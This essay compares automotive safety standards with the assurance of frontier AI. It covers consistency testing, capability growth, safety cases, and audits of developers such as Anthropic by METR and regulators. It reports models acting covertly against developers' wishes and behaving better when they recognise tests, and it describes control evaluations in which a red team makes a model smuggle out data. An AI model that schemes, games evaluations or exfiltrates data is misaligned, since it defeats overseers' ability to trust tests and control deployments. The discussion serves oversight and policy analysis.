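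Data controls need more change. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers check that a dataset covers the input space, but the agent's input space includes any request, file or web page, so nobody can say what complete coverage would be. Frontier developers also use data controls to keep a model from learning something, which carmakers seldom do. They may remove texts about biological or chemical weapons, for example, whereas a carmaker adds images of wheelchair users so that its detector learns to find them. Feakins and colleagues think the training data are too vast for developers to remove such knowledge completely, so developers also have to put guardrails around the model and train it to refuse.

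### Testing for consistency

Many of the tests in these standards can be applied to frontier AI. Testers can inject faults by giving an AI agent a misleading file or a tool that fails, and people who did not develop the system can run the tests. But the agent may give different answers to the same request, so passing a test once is weak evidence.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and asked them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. All five solved every family at least once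 in four tries, so they had the ability to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

Chance explains much of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. An agent takes far more than four steps, and if each of 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error that nobody catches, almost one task in ten contains such an error.

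The benchmark does not measure the failure rate of a coding agent. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for refund code. Each task also allows only one reply, while an agent can run its code and correct mistakes. The shop could still use the method by rewording each test request several ways, running each version repeatedly, and counting the task as passed only if every run is safe. The researchers also wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them, which helps keep the answers out of future training data.

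### A model that recognises the test

A pedestrian detector gives the same output for an image on the test bench as on the road, but a frontier model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which extra training cut scheming (covert actions against the developer's wishes) from over 10% of cases to under 1%. In the same experiments, the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests, and recognising them reduced the covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

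This undermines the calculation behind SOTIF's validation targets, which assumes that the failure rate is the same in the test and on the road. By that calculation, 3,000 tasks without a covert action would support a claim that the model acts covertly in fewer than one task in 1,000. But if the model recognises 90% of the tasks as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative, and they support a claim of fewer than one in 100. The developer doesn't know what share of the tasks the model recognises, so it can't correct for this by running ten times as many. It has to make tests harder to distinguish from real work, or rely on safeguards that still work if the model misbehaves.

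### Monitoring, and how soon the analysis is out of date

Monitoring in use may transfer best to frontier AI. The shop can log every command the agent runs and every file it changes, and it can restore the old code. A car keeps no record of a pedestrian it never detected, and a carmaker cannot undo a collision. Feakins and colleagues add that frontier developers already publish test results and system cards, which describe a model's risks and the measures against them. These could provide information for a hazard log like the one UL 4600 requires.

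The log has to be updated as the model becomes more capable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

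ISO took six years to get from the first work on SOTIF to the full standard. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept growing at its current rate, it would double 6.7 times in just two years, roughly a hundredfold increase. A committee that began with an agent capable of 27-hour tasks would finish those two years with one capable of 2,700-hour tasks, more than a year of full-time work for a person. The committee's hazard analysis would probably have assumed that people could follow what the agent was doing.

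The uncertainty in METR's time-horizon measurements gives the committee little extra time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only about four months. METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might change the doubling time. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, far below what a safety function needs, so it indicates how much an agent can attempt but not how safely it works.

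A standard for frontier AI would therefore do better to specify the procedure than the list of hazards. It could require a new analysis for each new model, just as ISO/PAS 8800 requires reapproval after retraining. The shop would need to know when its supplier replaces the model, because the replacement could change the item even if nobody at the shop touched it.

### What the developers and the UK institute have built

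Frontier developers have adopted the safety case more readily than any other part of functional-safety practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, started a research programme on them in 2024. AISI's researchers and their collaborators have since published templates and sketches for several kinds of safety-case argument.

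An inability argument claims that a model cannot do serious harm even if somebody tries to make it. In the cyber version that Goemans and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer identifies ways a model could help an attacker, designs tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them even when skilled testers try their best to get it to succeed. The developer does not have to predict how people will use the model or estimate exposure, so the argument is a sensible approach when use is open-ended. But as models become able to complete longer tasks, the argument will eventually fail and the developer will need another.

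A control argument assumes that the model may be hostile. Korbak and colleagues, from AISI and the research group Redwood Research, sketched one in 2025 for an agent working inside an AI company. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, makes a model try to smuggle out data while the company's safeguards are running. The company must argue that the red team drew out the model's full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. The argument does not depend on the model behaving well when it recognises a test. The automotive standards don't cover a component that might work against its own monitor, so this is an addition by frontier AI researchers.

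Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think frontier AI researchers have borrowed too selectively from traditional safety cases. They say the researchers adopted the idea of a safety case, its diagrams and its reputation in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but left out much of the work that earned that reputation. A traditional safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas most frontier AI safety cases are about whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they passed their tests.

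They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In the cyber template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object to reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.

The criticism about development is persuasive when the developer writes the case, because the developer chose the training data and methods and can explain them. It is less fair to an outside body such as AISI, which often receives a model that has already been trained. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the frontier papers briefly mention earlier stages. Their own example divides the controls for each hazard between development, deployment and the period afterwards. However, its top claim,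 that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", specifies no deployment and gives no number, so an assessor would struggle to decide what would disprove it.

### Khlaaf's criticism

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the more serious accusation that the industry's use of safety terms is "safety revisionism". Both are researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who has applied the older methods to this kind of model, as lead author of OpenAI's 2022 framework for Codex.

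They say developers have changed the meaning of three terms:

| Term | In safety or security engineering | As AI developers use it, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from intolerable risk of harm in a particular use | Whether a model follows human intentions, or what it is capable of |
| Safety case | An argument that a system meets a risk threshold set beforehand | In Google DeepMind's policy, a basis for setting the target |
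| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test how well an organisation detects and responds | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

The second row matters most for an assessor. If the same document sets the target and shows that the system meets it, the developer can choose a target the system already meets.

Khlaaf and Myers West also criticize the thresholds in frontier AI policies. Under IEC 61508, a SIL 1 safety function may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and a SIL 4 function in 0.001% to 0.01%. They find no comparable figures in the frontier policies, in which companies promise that models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term. They contrast this with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. In their view, engineers should calculate such risks, and democratic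 institutions should decide which are acceptable. AI companies now do both, and justify weaker thresholds by citing the need to stay ahead of China.

The objections to the terms are sound, and developers could meet most of them by stating the use, the threshold and who set it. But the comparison with established industries overstates how much carmakers differ from AI developers, because ISO 21448 and UL 4600 also let the developer propose the acceptable risk, and the EU's figure for automated vehicles is only indicative. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly discuss military uses, where a government customer could impose a threshold in the contract. They also dismissed many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative, which was easier to defend in April 2025, when models could complete hour-long software tasks, than it is now.

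### Does the function have to be bounded?

Developers can reply that the older methods assume a system has a bounded function. An engineer can list the ways a brake may fail because a brake has only one function. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, and expect many quantitative methods to be difficult to apply to frontier AI. For example, it is already difficult to prove mathematically that much simpler software behaves correctly.

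Khlaaf and Myers West accept the premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They consider "general" safety impossible to assess and point out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Somebody therefore has to assess the model separately for each critical use. If a hospital wants the agent to maintain its prescription system, that use is the item to be assessed, and good scores on general tests are not enough.

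This is right for the shop and the hospital. A bounded deployment can have an item definition, a hazard analysis and enforceable requirements, and the model's generality does not justify omitting them. The developers' reply is stronger when the harm does not depend on any one deployment. A criminal can open an ordinary account, describe the use as software development, and ask for parts of an attack in separate conversations. The criminal is the customer in this case, so no customer's safety case covers it. Only the developer can test beforehand what the model would contribute to such an attack, and only a company that runs the model for many customers can look for the pattern across accounts.

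## Who checks frontier developers' claims

For many risks, only the developer of a frontier model can run the tests, so everyone else depends on what the developer reports. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Developers now make such claims under a Californian law, an EU code, an international management standard and a White House accord. The four differ in who, if anyone, can reject a claim.

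### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

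The developer decides which standards are relevant and how much of each to adopt. It could say it drew on ISO/IEC 42001 when designing its risk process, without listing the parts it left out. Clause 4.2 of ISO 26262 is stricter, because it requires a reason for every requirement a developer does not meet. SB 53 also sets no minimum amount of outside assessment. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

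The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can also object that a framework omits a required topic, but cannot reject a threshold for being too lenient.

A developer that risks a fine for each broken promise has a reason to promise little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin about the "frontier compliance framework", which Anthropic published to comply with SB 53. Calvin considers the framework weaker than Anthropic's own safety policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends it as necessary for flexibility. Given the risk of fines, he has a point, but the public is left with an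 enforceable framework that makes modest commitments and a more demanding safety policy that the company can rewrite.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month. Under Article 55 of the Act, a developer that does not follow the Code must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

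Developers that sign define their own risk levels, decide which are acceptable, and may not release a model that exceeds the acceptable ones. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. A developer may skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

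The developer also judges how much access an evaluator needs. The Code offers some guidance and gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. By comparison, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for a preliminary assessment before release. It based its conclusions mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic may not have intended that assessment to satisfy the Code.

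Under the Code's recitals, a developer may use alternatives to the Code's measures if it can demonstrate equal or better safety. This resembles ISO 26262's rule on substituting methods, except that a public authority can judge the substitute. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's framework and a report on each model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can therefore reject a developer's view of what risk is acceptable, which California's attorney general cannot do. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so a model can reach customers while officials are still reading the report.

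### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation writes a policy, assesses the risks and effects of its AI, chooses from a list of 38 controls, and audits itself. It may tailor the list by leaving out a control if it records the reason in a "statement of applicability". An outside certifier can refuse the certificate if the reason is poor. Certifiers can obtain accreditation for this work, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for them.

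The certification firm Schellman issued Anthropic a certificate in January 2025. Like the ISO/PAS 8800 process certificates, it covers procedures, while the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

A certified company can still fail to run an important safeguard. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August risk report that these classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had received its certificate before the gap began. Certification auditors examine a sample of procedures and records, and need not check that a particular filter is on for every stream of conversations. An auditor of the classifiers themselves could have compared the number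 of conversations with the number the classifiers had processed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment argues for eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support the one about hidden misalignment, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misbehaviour, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Each of the four supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

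Several modest reasons can together make a strong one, but only if, as with redundant detectors, they do not share a cause of failure. For example, if models recognise tests and behave well in them, the results could mislead Anthropic about both its earlier and its current models. The report lists among its limitations that it may underestimate this awareness. It also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent checker because it is Anthropic's own model.

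For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had also given written answers and let the reviewers interview staff. The October review is therefore closer to a confirmation review of one document than to a full functional safety assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions.

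METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. This inability argument is a reasonable basis for a claim about July's models, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

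The doubt about the methods is the more serious criticism. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider puts the chance of high risk at 10%, and that the methods always rate a low risk as "low". If they also rate a high risk as "low" 60% of the time, a "low" rating reduces the outsider's estimate only to about 6%. If they make that mistake 5% of the time, the estimate falls to about 0.6%. An assessor therefore needs to know how often a test misses a high risk, as well as the test's result.

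In May, METR (2026) had already accepted Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but rejected the argument for it. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. A functional safety assessor could have accepted such a case on condition that the developer repaired the argument, whereas METR could only publish its objections and recommend improvements.

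### More access, and more redactions

Anthropic has since changed the terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR used extensive non-public data for two publications in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagree about how to interpret Anthropic's own rule, and METR has no power to settle the disagreement.

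The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

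*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

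The criticism of METR's authority is correct, and the October terms do not change that. The criticism of its independence needs more qualification, because METR did the Mythos 5.1 evaluation without pay and has published objections that an evaluator eager to please Anthropic would have softened. Its candour is encouraging, but a company should not be able to end an outside check because it dislikes the results.

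### Hiring auditors before the criteria exist

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members that oversees the other three layers. The controls should cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and keep models from breaking into computer systems.

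The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." California could still punish a developer for a materially false statement about such an audit if the statement concerned catastrophic risk, but not for failing to hold an audit.

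The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. By then, SpaceX represented xAI in the accord. The companies are to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

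An audit compares what a company does with set criteria. An auditor hired in December will have the accord's general aims and the company's plan for controls, but may have to wait a month for the minimum standards. Suppose an agent opens a website during a test without anyone having authorised the visit. One auditor might count this as accessing an outside system in an unintended way, while another might count only a break-in. Until there is a written standard, neither auditor can show that the company has failed.

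The company also has to choose an auditor without knowing exactly which skills the work will require. If it asks the auditor to help draft the standards, the auditor will later assess its own advice, which the rules for accredited product certifiers are meant to prevent. But an auditor hired early can learn how the company works and object to a weak draft. The audit also has no deadline, so it can wait until the standards are ready.

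Who writes the standards therefore matters more than a month's delay. A company that writes its own can choose to require no more than it already does. Khlaaf and Myers West made the same objection to safety cases that set their own targets. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which would at least let outsiders compare the audits if the companies published them, but none of the four layers includes publication.

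Under an executive order of 2 June, federal agencies can also review some models before release. The review is voluntary and gives the government no power to approve or block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, a coalition asked the president to release the still-confidential framework for these reviews, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

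### How these checks compare with those on cars

| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | Access | What the public sees | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 assessment | The vehicle manufacturer, which may use its own staff | Safety documents and test results | Usually nothing | None in law, but a rejection undermines the claim to comply |
| ISO/PAS 8800 process certificate | The developer | Procedures and project records | A short certificate or announcement | None |
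| EU approval of a driverless vehicle | The manufacturer chooses the authority and pays the testing company | Safety documents, management system and vehicle tests | The approval, but not the full safety case | Yes, before sale |
| SB 53 | The state funds its attorney general; the developer chooses any outside assessor | Published documents and reports to the state | The framework and model reports, with redactions | None, but the state can seek penalties |
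| EU Code of Practice | The developer chooses the evaluators; the Commission supervises | The model and relevant information | Summaries, where needed | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The developer | Procedures and a sample of records | A certificate | None |
| METR's October review | Anthropic engaged METR | The internal risk report | The full review, though Anthropic could have vetoed it | None |
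| METR's embedded team | Anthropic chose METR | Nearly that of Anthropic's own risk team | Conclusions, with some evidence redacted | None |
| White House accord | Each company | Not specified | No duty to publish | None; the auditor reports to a board committee |

In the EU, an authority outside the company has to approve a driverless vehicle before the first sale. None of the checks on frontier models requires outside approval before release. METR's reviews are more transparent than the automotive checks, though, because anyone can read why METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

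### Accredited auditors and a register of departures

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, recommends mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings, and a formal evaluation of auditors that could include accreditation. In January 2026, AVERI, a research institute founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed labelling each audit of a frontier developer with one of four assurance levels, so that readers can tell a brief review from one with deep access.

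An accreditation body could limit each auditor's scope, for example to cyber safeguards but not biological ones. It could also withdraw accreditation from an auditor that approved poor work. These powers would address some of Gyges's objections, provided the law required an accredited audit and the developer could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding. Accredited auditors would still feel pressure to please the developers who pay them. Regulators could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.

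Each entry in a public register of departures could give the requirement, what the developer did instead, the rationale, the reviewer, and when the departure ends. The ISO/IEC 42001 statement of applicability already contains some of this information, and METR's table of redacted evidence shows that a company can describe the subject of a secret without revealing it. Outsiders would have learned from an entry that the classifiers were off for the contractors' conversations and who had accepted this. But a developer can register only the departures it knows about. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap, only an auditor with access to the records could have found it.

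A team of 20 auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a developer just above SB 53's threshold, and 0.02% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The larger companies can easily afford it. Delay would probably bother them more, since a month of evaluation is long when competitors release models every few weeks. A smaller developer would have a better argument for a lighter audit or public funding.

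Developers have good reasons to keep research methods secret, and announcing that a filter is off could help an attacker. A register could show an entry about a disabled filter to a regulator immediately and publish it after the developer has closed the gap. SB 53, a partial model for this, lets developers redact sensitive material from published documents, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Developers have much less reason to keep an auditor's overall conclusion secret.

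Few people can judge both a safety argument and a frontier model, and developers employ many of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one small organisation was assessing four of the largest developers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules on auditors' friendships and former employers would reduce the supply further. Regulators could start by requiring auditors to disclose such ties and barring the most serious conflicts, while paying to train more people. If regulators accredited large consulting firms that lacked the expertise, the audits would look independent but find little.

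One objection to an official list of misalignment tests is that it would be premature, because nobody yet knows which tests reliably detect misalignment. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods support this objection. The list could soon be out of date, and developers would train models to pass the tests on it. A certificate based on such a list might be worse than no certificate if customers relied on it.

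This is a good argument against issuing pass marks for models now, but a much weaker one against setting rules for the audit itself. A regulator can already specify what an auditor may see, who can dismiss it, which conflicts it must disclose and what it must publish. It can also require developers to record any departures from the framework they have adopted. It can do all this without knowing the right threshold for a dangerous capability, and the records would help whoever later sets one.
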